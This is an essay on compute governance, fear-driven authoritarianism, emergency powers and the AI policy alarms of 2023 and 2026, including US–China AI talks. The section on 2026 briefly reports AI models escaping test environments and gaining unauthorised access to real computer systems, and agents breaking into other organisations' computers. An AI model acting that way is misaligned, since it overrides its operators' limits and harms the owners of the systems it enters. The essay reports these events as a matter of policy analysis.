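Most practical proposals for limiting superintelligence rely on compute governance, which regulates AI by tracking and limiting the computing power used to train and run it. Governments can count chips more easily than they can track data and algorithms, which people can copy freely. Sastry and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI and several universities, generally favour this approach but warn that governments could use it to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Thiel called their report a blueprint for totalitarianism, according to New Humanist.

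The proposed methods would reveal different things. The table combines ideas from Sastry and colleagues with the cameras and monitored entrances described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Method | What inspectors would learn | What they would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from cloud companies | Who rents very large amounts of computing power, and how much | What the customer's programs do |
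| A registry of AI chips | Who owns each chip and when it changes hands | What the chip is doing |
| Cameras and monitored entrances at data centres | Whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips | What the chips are computing |
| Monitoring of workloads | How much computing a job uses, and whether it looks like training or everyday use | The content of the job, if the system is well designed |

None of these methods would show what someone types on a laptop. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer devices and small-scale computing. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. Renting enough computing power to reach that threshold would have cost at least $100 million when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

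Workload monitoring is the most intrusive method. A data centre that runs a chatbot handles millions of private conversations, which a crude monitoring system could expose. Designers might avoid this by having the chips report only whether a job complied with the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no. Much of that technology was still at an early stage in 2024.

Privacy is also only part of the problem, because an authority can have a great deal of power without reading anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let existing AI services continue but require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could disable remotely. A government with that power could shut down the computers an opposition newspaper relied on.

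Some people who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe oppose strict controls for this reason. They reject the common comparison with uranium, whose two main uses are bombs and electricity. Inspectors can track uranium without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and these critics know of no technical method for identifying only the dangerous ones while protecting everyone else's privacy. Whoever ran the system of controls would have power over a resource much of the economy needed, at a time when several democracies are already weakening. Sastry and colleagues, who use the uranium comparison themselves, accept that it is imperfect in this respect.

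The reply that regulators need to watch only a few large data centres is convincing for now but may not remain so. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Even if that cost only halved each year, a system that took $100 million to train would take about $100,000 ten years later. To enforce a permanent ban on such a system, inspectors would eventually have to watch universities and small firms, and the problem would start to resemble Bostrom's homemade bombs. Rather than extend inspections that far, Sastry and colleagues would use the most powerful computers, which governments can still control, to develop defences against what people might do with weaker ones. A temporary halt on the largest systems therefore carries less risk of wide surveillance than a permanent ban on a particular ability.

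### AI without regulation can also concentrate power

Unregulated AI could itself lead to tyranny, a possibility that comparing regulation with freedom leaves out. Three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the large data centres that rent out computing power for AI. New Humanist reports that Elon Musk, who now has his own AI company, accused Google DeepMind in 2016 of wanting "one mind to rule the world". If the first state or company to build a superintelligence could dominate all the others, it could become an authority that no one could remove, even without a treaty.

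Suppose, as a made-up example, that strict controls would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 2% to 8%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should reject the controls, because the total risk rises from 12% to 13%, but someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction should accept them, because the weighted total falls from 11% to 9%. If unregulated AI already carried a 6% risk of permanent tyranny, the first person should accept the controls too, because the total would fall from 16% to 13%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an argument based only on the tyranny that regulation might cause, or only on the extinction it might prevent, is incomplete.

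Regulation can also strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. Sastry and colleagues warn that if governments gain more control over computing power, corporations may try to use that control for their own ends. One example would be a licensing system that only the largest companies could afford.

### Courts, expiry dates and the right to leave

Democracies have ways to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, and courts can strike down particular orders. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators can demand, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, and a review of every threshold at least once a year.

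New Humanist warns that in a panic, AI experts would dismiss such safeguards as luxuries because "extinction has no appeals process". But most of them take little time. A court can review a shutdown order after the machines are off, and a sunset clause doesn't delay anything. The harder problem is that legislators may renew a power routinely, particularly if nobody can tell whether the danger has passed. An expiry date gives opponents a regular chance to object, but they may still lack the votes to block renewal.

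These safeguards do not restrain a state without independent courts. China's government can already watch its citizens closely, so rules on large data centres might add little to its domestic control. A treaty could still help Beijing if it supplied new monitoring technology or a respectable reason for using such technology. Negotiators could reduce that risk by limiting inspections to equipment and excluding records of individual users.

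The most obvious safeguard against abuse by a global authority is a right to withdraw, because the authority would then have to keep its members' consent. However, a state could also leave to race for superintelligence, so the easier a treaty is to leave, the less it reassures rivals who distrust each other. Legal drafting can't completely remove this conflict, but a long notice period with continued inspections would give the other states time to respond.

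### Testing the argument

Most steps in the argument are claims about what people and governments do, so evidence could support or undermine them. A survey experiment could test whether a warning about AI makes people more willing to accept exceptional powers. The questions would have to separate ordinary regulation from warrantless searches, rule by decree or a delayed election. Polls that find large majorities for safety standards do not measure support for any of those. Researchers have asked similar questions about terrorism and pandemics.

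Researchers can check the record to see whether governments bypass ordinary procedure after an alarm about AI. They could list the AI measures that followed each alarm and note whether a legislature voted on them, whether courts could review them and when they expired. The list would have to include alarms after which governments took no new powers, or it would make fear look more dangerous than it is. To test whether powers outlast the fear, researchers could compare emergency laws that had sunset clauses with similar laws that did not. But governments may attach sunset clauses mainly to powers they don't expect to need for long, so the clauses might not be the cause of any difference.

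Critics could test the claim about surveillance by checking what regulators do with the information they collect. If an agency set up to watch for dangerous training runs began answering police requests about individual customers, that would be strong evidence of the shift toward surveillance that critics fear.

A world government that no one can remove has never existed, so the evidence on that outcome will remain indirect. International nuclear inspectors have monitored uranium for decades without becoming a world government, which is somewhat reassuring, but they never had the power to shut down a large part of the world economy. Evidence also can't show whether permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction. Some people think a future of lasting oppression and vast suffering would be worse than no future, while others think survival under any government leaves some hope that things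 will improve.

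## Evidence from terrorism, pandemics and climate change on fear and authoritarian rule

Terrorism and the Covid pandemic offer evidence on two steps in the critics' argument: that frightened people accept exceptional government powers, and that governments keep those powers afterwards. Researchers have often been able to compare what people wanted from their government before and after a terrorist attack, and the pandemic led governments around the world to restrict ordinary freedoms at about the same time. Both cases differ greatly from warnings about superintelligence.

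### Who becomes more authoritarian under threat

To measure authoritarian attitudes without asking about politics, survey researchers often ask which qualities people prefer in children, such as obedience or independence. The answers are fairly stable. When the British Election Study asked its respondents these questions three times within about a year, their scores correlated at about 0.75 from one round to another, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

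Psychologists disagree about how threat affects people who score high and low on authoritarianism. Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner argue in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism* (1997) and later work that authoritarianism is a wish for social unity that stays mostly dormant until "normative threat" activates it. Normative threat is a sense that leaders don't deserve trust or that people no longer share basic values. In their account, it makes authoritarian people more intolerant, while others stay as they are or become more tolerant.

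Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from two national surveys. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people who scored low on authoritarianism moved towards the hawkish views of those who scored high, who did not become more hawkish themselves. Their explanation is that authoritarian people already see the world as dangerous, so an attack changes their views little. This theory is more worrying for a democracy, because it implies that a frightening enough event can lead people who normally defend civil liberties to support authoritarian policies.

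Stevens and Banducci (2022), in *What Are You Afraid of?*, found both patterns after a single event. On 22 May 2017, during a British general election campaign, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The British Election Study was interviewing about 1,000 people a day at the time. The share of respondents who named terrorism, security or immigration as the country's most important issue rose from 12% before the bombing to 33% after it.

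On a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), the least authoritarian respondents were about 9 points further right if they named terrorism than if they did not. Among the most authoritarian, the difference was only about 2 points, as Hetherington and Suhay would expect. But authoritarian respondents were further right if they felt distant from both main parties and their leaders, as Feldman and Stenner would expect.

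Whose attitudes change after an attack may therefore depend on how politicians respond. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Republicans and Democrats sang "God Bless America" together on the steps of the Capitol, which probably reassured people who value unity. After the 2017 attacks in Britain, the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn linked them to British foreign policy and cuts in police funding, and newspapers condemned his past relations with the Irish Republican Army.

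The bombing came at an arbitrary moment in the survey, so it probably caused the rise in concern about terrorism, but the link between that concern and people's other views is only a correlation. Stevens and Banducci also looked mainly at conservative opinions, such as support for keeping nuclear submarines. Someone can become more conservative without wanting to suspend elections or ignore the courts.

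### How much terrorism changes attitudes

The largest review of this research, Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, combines 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. The table gives the average correlations between people's attitudes and their exposure to terrorism, or their fear or anger about it. The last two rows are parts of the general conservative shift.

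| Attitude | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Hostility to other groups | 0.13 |
| Conservative shift in general | 0.13 |
| Support for the nation and its leaders | 0.09 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.17 |
| Support for security at the expense of civil liberties | 0.16 |

The attitudes that matter most to critics of AI alarm have the highest correlations in the table, but even these are small. A correlation of 0.17 means that terrorism accounts for about 3% of the variation in authoritarian attitudes. To illustrate the average effects, Godefroidt imagines someone who feels neutral about illegal immigrants, at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Terrorism would move that person to about 43.

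Even these figures may overstate terrorism's effect. Almost half of the studies were surveys taken at a single time, and people who already value order may worry more about terrorism. The average correlation with conservative views was 0.18 in studies of people's feelings about terrorism, but only 0.07 in studies that used a real attack or news of one.

The best-designed studies still find some effect. *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes* (Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, 2022) used data from a website where thousands of British voters a day were recording their opinions when terrorists attacked London Bridge in 2017 and again in 2019. Support for restrictive security policies rose after both attacks.

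The tendency to rally behind leaders is much less reliable. In Godefroidt's review, it was substantial in the United States (0.16), weak in most other countries (0.05) and absent in Israel. Much of it came from support for President George W. Bush after 2001. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) similarly found that much of the European evidence came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

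Only 7% of the studies in Godefroidt's review followed people over time, so the review offers little evidence about how long the changes last. Only seven studies took place outside the West, none of them in China.

A broader survey suggests the link isn't limited to terrorism. PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected* describes a study of 84,677 people in 59 countries. People who felt more threatened were more likely to favour rule by a strongman, by the army, or by experts who decide without consulting the public. The study measured support for authoritarian government directly, but it was a single survey, so it can't show that the fear came first. Someone living under a failing government may have good reason both to feel unsafe and to want a different system.

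### Reminders of climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison with AI in some ways, because it is gradual, involves the whole world and has no attacker. In 2012 Immo Fritsche and colleagues reported that reminding German and British people of the dangers of climate change made them more authoritarian in general and harsher towards groups such as drug dealers and violent offenders. Fritsche's explanation is that a huge threat makes people feel they have lost control of their lives. They recover some sense of control by identifying with a group that can act, and they turn against anyone who seems to weaken it.

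The finding about dangerous groups did not hold up in a larger test that Fritsche helped to run. *The Effect of Climate Change Threat on Public Attitudes* (Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen, 2024) reports three experiments on White British adults. In the first, half of the 616 participants read 18 facts about what climate change would do to Britain, including a projected rise of more than 500% in heat deaths by the 2080s. The other half read neutral facts, such as the length of the River Severn. Everyone then answered questions about their mood and sleep, because threats are thought to affect attitudes most once people stop consciously thinking about them. Finally, they rated various groups from 1 to 10.

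Reading about climate change worsened people's mood but hardly changed their ratings of the groups. The average rating for dangerous groups was 2.37 among people who had read about climate change and 2.38 among the rest. For Muslims and Pakistanis, the averages were 6.03 and 5.96, respectively. The earlier study had found a large effect on views of dangerous groups with only 55 participants, and small samples often exaggerate effects. But the ratings of dangerous groups were already so low that they had little room to fall. Shanaah and colleagues kept their results on authoritarian aggression for a different publication, so this failed replication concerns prejudice and does not directly test the earlier finding on authoritarian attitudes.

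The reminder did have the effect Fritsche's theory predicts on people who strongly doubted that Britain could cut its emissions, making their views of Muslims and Pakistanis more negative. Views became more positive among people who were confident that it could. Shanaah and colleagues had planned to explore this possibility but had not predicted it, so the result could have been due to chance. That became less likely when they found the same pattern for some minorities in two further experiments, with 587 and 535 people.

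If this applies to AI, the most dangerous message for a democracy would be that catastrophe is coming and the country can't do anything about it. A warning that also describes promising remedies, as Roniger's hopeful article did, would carry less risk.

People may also direct their anger at the wrong target. The preprint *Authoritarian Reactive Climate Anger Displacement Effect (ARCADE)* reports a YouGov experiment with 1,967 people. The results support the idea that authoritarian people who learn about climate change redirect their anger from those in power to people who do not conform. But FORRT's *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information* records a failed 2024 attempt to replicate a related finding, that threats make authoritarian people seek out information that agrees with them.

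### States of emergency and democratic decline

Small changes in opinion matter less if governments need little public support to take new powers. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy had, for example, a 2% chance of starting to decline in a normal year, it would have a 3.5% chance in a year with an emergency.

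Lührmann and Rooney explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), a Swedish research institute that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy substantially weakened or broke down. They then compared periods with and without a declared emergency, allowing for differences in wealth and inequality.

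Turkey is their main example. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. The government jailed more than 40,000 people it accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

Turkey also shows why the 75% figure may not measure the effect of emergency powers. A country where officers attempt a coup is already in trouble, and its democracy might have declined without any decree. A leader who intends to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency as a convenient first step, and then the intention explains both the emergency and the decline. An earlier edition of the research, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make the patient worse. That edition estimated the increase at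 59%, so the estimate also depends on choices about data and method.

A better test would compare countries that faced similar crises but did not all declare an emergency. Even that would leave some doubt, since governments that don't declare one may already be more committed to democracy.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, finds little solid evidence for the common belief that terrorism leads to democratic decline. It tentatively concludes that terrorism does most of its damage by speeding up the growth of the state and making democratic politics more hostile. Emergency powers may therefore not be the main route from fear to authoritarian government. For AI, this suggests critics should watch the permanent agencies governments set up as closely as any temporary decree.

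### What governments did during Covid

The pandemic shows how governments use emergency powers more clearly than most crises do, because the virus reached democracies and dictatorships alike, whatever their leaders intended. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors elections and democracy, found that 61% of countries had imposed restrictions that were "illegal, disproportionate, indefinite or unnecessary", as reported by New Statesman (2021).

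V-Dem tracked 144 countries and combined seven types of violation into one index. By this stricter measure, 44 countries, 30 of them autocracies, had committed major violations by July 2021, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*. Most democracies had committed minor or moderate violations.

The type of restriction can help indicate a government's motives. *COVID-19 and shrinking civic spaces* counts 108 countries that restricted public gatherings between February and July 2020, and 42 that restricted free expression. Limits on expression are much harder to justify on medical grounds than bans on gatherings, which can slow an infection, although some governments argued that they were fighting false information. In V-Dem's data, restrictions on the media were by far the most common type of violation.

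The number of countries with no violations of democratic standards, or only minor ones, rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* (December 2020) had already found that new measures respected these standards better than those of the first wave. In many democracies, courts and parliaments had forced governments to weaken or withdraw measures, including some that were useful against the virus.

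Elections mostly went ahead too. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, but held about twice as many on schedule. Postponement was common only in the first months. Every democracy that postponed an election in the first eight months of 2020 also agreed on a new date.

These figures count against the idea that emergency restrictions usually become permanent. But they describe what governments did, and a government can stop using a power while keeping the law that grants it, so they don't show how many of the powers lapsed. A government can also find a new reason for an old power, as Hungary's did in 2022 when it replaced its pandemic emergency with one over the war in Ukraine.

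Hungary's democracy had been weakening since 2010. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites studies that found the pandemic had increased executive power in other countries where democracy was already declining, such as El Salvador, India and Indonesia. Other studies found that the pandemic did not deepen democratic decline in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Countries with a stronger rule of law were at lower risk. The Israel Democracy Institute similarly concludes that emergency measures in India and Hungary sped up an erosion of democracy that had already begun. An alarm about AI would probably be most dangerous in countries where democracy is already weakening, and the state of a country's courts before the alarm may matter more than how frightened its people become.

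### What differs when people fear AI

Terrorism gives people an enemy to blame, and blame seems to matter. In Godefroidt's review, terrorism had an average correlation of 0.15 with hostility towards groups that people strongly associate with the attackers, such as Muslims after an Islamist attack, and 0.09 with hostility towards groups with no such association. A pandemic gives people no enemy to blame, but anyone can carry the virus, so governments had a reason to control everyone's movements.

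An AI system that escapes control has no obvious human group behind it, and the natural targets to restrict are the companies that build such systems. A government can inspect a data centre without confining people to their homes. Fear of AI may also turn people against the state, because governments buy AI for their armies and police. People who fear AI because it could help officials watch them are unlikely to accept more surveillance as the remedy.

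Terrorism is a closer comparison when people worry about human misuse of AI, which was the more common concern in the Quinnipiac poll. If people fear that a terrorist will design a virus with a chatbot, the police have suspects to look for and a reason to read private conversations. A government could also present China as the enemy, which would appeal to the same hostility that terrorism arouses.

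Fear can make people cautious rather than aggressive. *Threat, anxiety, and support of antiterrorism policies* used a national American survey and found that people who felt anxious about terrorism tended to avoid risks, which could weaken support for dangerous military action. People who perceived a threat without that anxiety were more inclined to retaliate. Anxiety about AI might similarly lead people to favour a pause, which is cautious but need not be authoritarian.

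Worry about jobs and worry about extinction could also have different political effects. The 59-country study included worry about unemployment in its measure of threat, which gives some reason to expect that people who fear AI will take their work would support strong leaders. But the measure combined this worry with others, including war and terrorism, so the study can't show the effect of worry about unemployment alone. Politicians can exploit the grievances of workers who expect to lose their jobs, by promising them protection or blaming foreigners. Someone who worries about extinction may be more attracted to quick decisions by experts, which the same study counted as authoritarian if the public had no say.

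The American survey by Bullock and colleagues offers weak evidence about AI itself, since supporters of slowing it down tended to trust government less than other people did. But people who distrust government can still hold authoritarian attitudes. In Feldman and Stenner's theory, believing that leaders have failed activates those attitudes. By autumn 2026, most American voters thought their leaders took the risks of AI too lightly, and the heads of the leading companies were arguing in public about what to do. People who value unity may find this more disturbing than the technology.

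People might also accept harsh measures for one problem without wanting an authoritarian government. *Becoming authoritarian for the greater good?* (2022) makes this argument about Covid and climate change. A survey that asked only about strong leaders would miss people who reject dictatorship but would let officials search AI companies without a warrant. An experiment on AI warnings should therefore ask about specific powers as well as strong leaders. It should also compare warnings about job losses with warnings about losing control of AI.

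### Whether China's rulers gain from concern about AI

Autocracies committed most of the major violations during Covid, so alarm may be more useful to an existing authoritarian government than to a democratic one. The research on states of emergency doesn't test this, because it covers only democracies. China's leaders also have less need for public fear than elected politicians do, since they can restrict a technology without persuading voters that it is dangerous. Respondents in the Chinese surveys described earlier were mostly optimistic about AI and still strongly supported state regulation.

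China's government has used AI regulation for political ends as well as for safety. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. These rules protect the Communist Party whether or not anyone is worried about superintelligence. Greater public concern could later give officials a more respectable reason for them, particularly abroad.

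Concern about AI could become a problem for the party if it centres on surveillance, as it did among Corvino and Li's students, because the Chinese state is a major user of surveillance technology. Emergency controls can reduce support for a government even in an authoritarian country, as they did during Covid. In November 2022, protests against lockdowns spread across several Chinese cities, and within weeks the government abandoned most of the controls.

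## What followed the public alarms over AI in 2023 and 2026

AI has caused two large public alarms. The warnings in 2023 concerned systems that nobody had built. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and some of the people who built such systems had said publicly that they had no plan for controlling far more capable ones. Governments' responses to these alarms are better evidence of how alarm affects AI regulation than their responses to terrorism or Covid, although the second alarm is only a few months old.

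### From the pause letter to Bletchley

On 22 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

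The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May was less specific. Its one sentence, reprinted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". People could sign it even if they disagreed about pauses and licences.

British policy changed during these months. A week after the pause letter, the government published an AI white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach, left oversight to existing regulators and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their joint statement referred to "existential threats". On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. In an October speech he quoted the extinction statement but said people did not need to lose sleep over the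 danger yet.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced AI.

Britain's AI summit is the clearest case in either year of alarm leading to an international step. The warnings came first, and the prime minister cited them. The same government had shown little interest in the subject ten weeks before it announced the summit, so a change of party can't explain the shift. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after leaving the European Union. The company heads gave him their warnings in person, which may have mattered more than public feeling.

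But the Bletchley declaration set no limits on AI and created no inspectors or penalties. Rivals can easily sign a text that requires nothing of them, so the Chinese and American signatures are weak evidence that either country would accept real restrictions. Two weeks later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

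### The retreat from safety

Later hosts dropped the word "safety" from the summits' names. At the Seoul meeting in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, but governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. There the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, though one of Britain's complaints was that it did not cover national security enough. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. By then Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

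The warnings of 2023 described a future catastrophe, no catastrophe came, and officials turned to other matters. Elections explain the timing of this shift at least as well as the difficulty of holding attention on a speculative risk. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which strengthened the argument that safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race to China.

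### The alarm of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. The company's reason, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), was that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. In April Anthropic withheld its new Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at defeating computer security. It gave selected companies early access so they could prepare defences.

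Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some of their evaluations, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. In August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. The 2023 letter had not led to even a short pause by one company.

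Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon's posts on X, which said Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger called the danger from current models low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superhuman system obey its creators.

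Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar quickly introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States had a federal regulator for it. Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

Coxon's warning contained little new. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off such a debate, when Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014 and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to talk about it in 2023. Ball argues that the AI industry has spent years preparing the public to believe such warnings, helped by a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

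But the stories can't explain the timing, because they were just as familiar in 2025. By September 2026, AI systems had done, on a small scale, some of what the warnings described. This supports the claim that people respond less when a risk seems speculative, and fits the shift Engagious saw in its focus groups after participants heard about the Hugging Face incident. Other things had changed too. Coxon was an insider giving up a job at a company about to sell shares to the public, and an American election was two months away.

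### Whether alarm produced the US–China talks

The United States and China took three steps on AI in 2026, which the table compares with Bletchley. None of the four required anyone to limit AI.

| Step | Alarm beforehand | Danger officials mentioned | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, Bletchley, November 2023 | Pause letter and extinction statement | Catastrophic harm | Britain's wish to lead on AI |
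| Plan for a dialogue, Beijing, May 2026 | Worry about hacking with Mythos | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Trade truce, Chinese fear of American hacking tools |
| Incident channel, Washington, September 2026 | Break-ins, employees' letter, resignation | Unspecified "risks" and "incidents" | Trade bargaining, a military near miss |
| "Guardrails", Shenzhen, November 2026 | Continuing debate, midterm campaign | Military decisions made without humans | Trade bargaining |

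The September alarm did not start the talks, because Trump and Xi had already agreed on a dialogue when Trump visited Beijing. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), dated 19 May, almost four months before Coxon resigned.

A narrower alarm probably did help. Mythos had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their networks. According to the South African news site TechCentral, officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system. Lawder reported for Reuters on 14 May that the two delegations planned a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

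DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* also points to the influence of Mythos. In it, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

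That is mostly fear of a rival, which made restraint harder in the game described earlier. Here it gave China a reason to talk, because rules on misuse and crisis communication could protect Chinese networks without slowing Chinese AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same point from the American side, telling CNBC that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". Both governments could agree to talk about AI while planning to keep competing.

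The September agreement is harder to explain. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, when the alarm was at its height, and the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. One difference is that the White House used the term "super intelligence", Trump's new name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

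*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would tell the other. Some compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was meant to prevent a war caused by misunderstanding and did not limit either country's weapons.

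Neither announcement mentioned the industry's warnings. The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", which is closer to the language of the warnings, but he need not have been responding to Coxon, since the presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons used the same idea.

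One alternative explanation is a military near miss. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report of 18 September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst realised that the intelligence was baseless. Two days after CNN's story, Bessent and Chinese negotiators met for eight hours in New York.

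Huxiu suggests that the dates are connected, but acknowledges that neither government has linked the two events. The timing is weak evidence, because the May agreement had already promised a dialogue and officials were meeting to prepare for Xi's visit. Still, an incident like this would be a good reason for a channel. If it was the reason, the channel would be a response to people trusting a faulty AI report rather than to the prospect of superintelligence.

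Trade is the other main explanation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the New York discussion of AI within consultations on economic and trade issues. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also extended their trade truce by two months and continued work on lower tariffs, while China agreed to import American coal. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, and a communication channel is an easy way to show progress. But the channel was not a last-minute addition, since American officials had announced plans for it before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Bessent had also pressed for it in New York, which suggests that at least one senior official thought an AI incident was a real possibility.

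The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November had the broadest reported result and the weakest documentation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent said on television that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

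"Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that someone signs a general plan and lets the machine select the targets. The 2024 statement was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The two countries' written statements on military AI had not clearly gone further after the alarm of 2026 than before it.

The rivalry also continued. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Just before Shenzhen, Washington tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Nathan Sears's theory would predict this if leaders still saw AI mainly as a contest between nations. The alarm may have brought more frequent talks on more serious subjects, but it has not made either government give up anything it wanted for the race.

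### Trump's dismissal and the midterm elections

Trump was the most prominent leader to call the danger unreal. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), he had "repeatedly dismissed" fears that AI could threaten humanity. On 6 October 2026, Rao still found little interest in regulation at the White House (*Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*).

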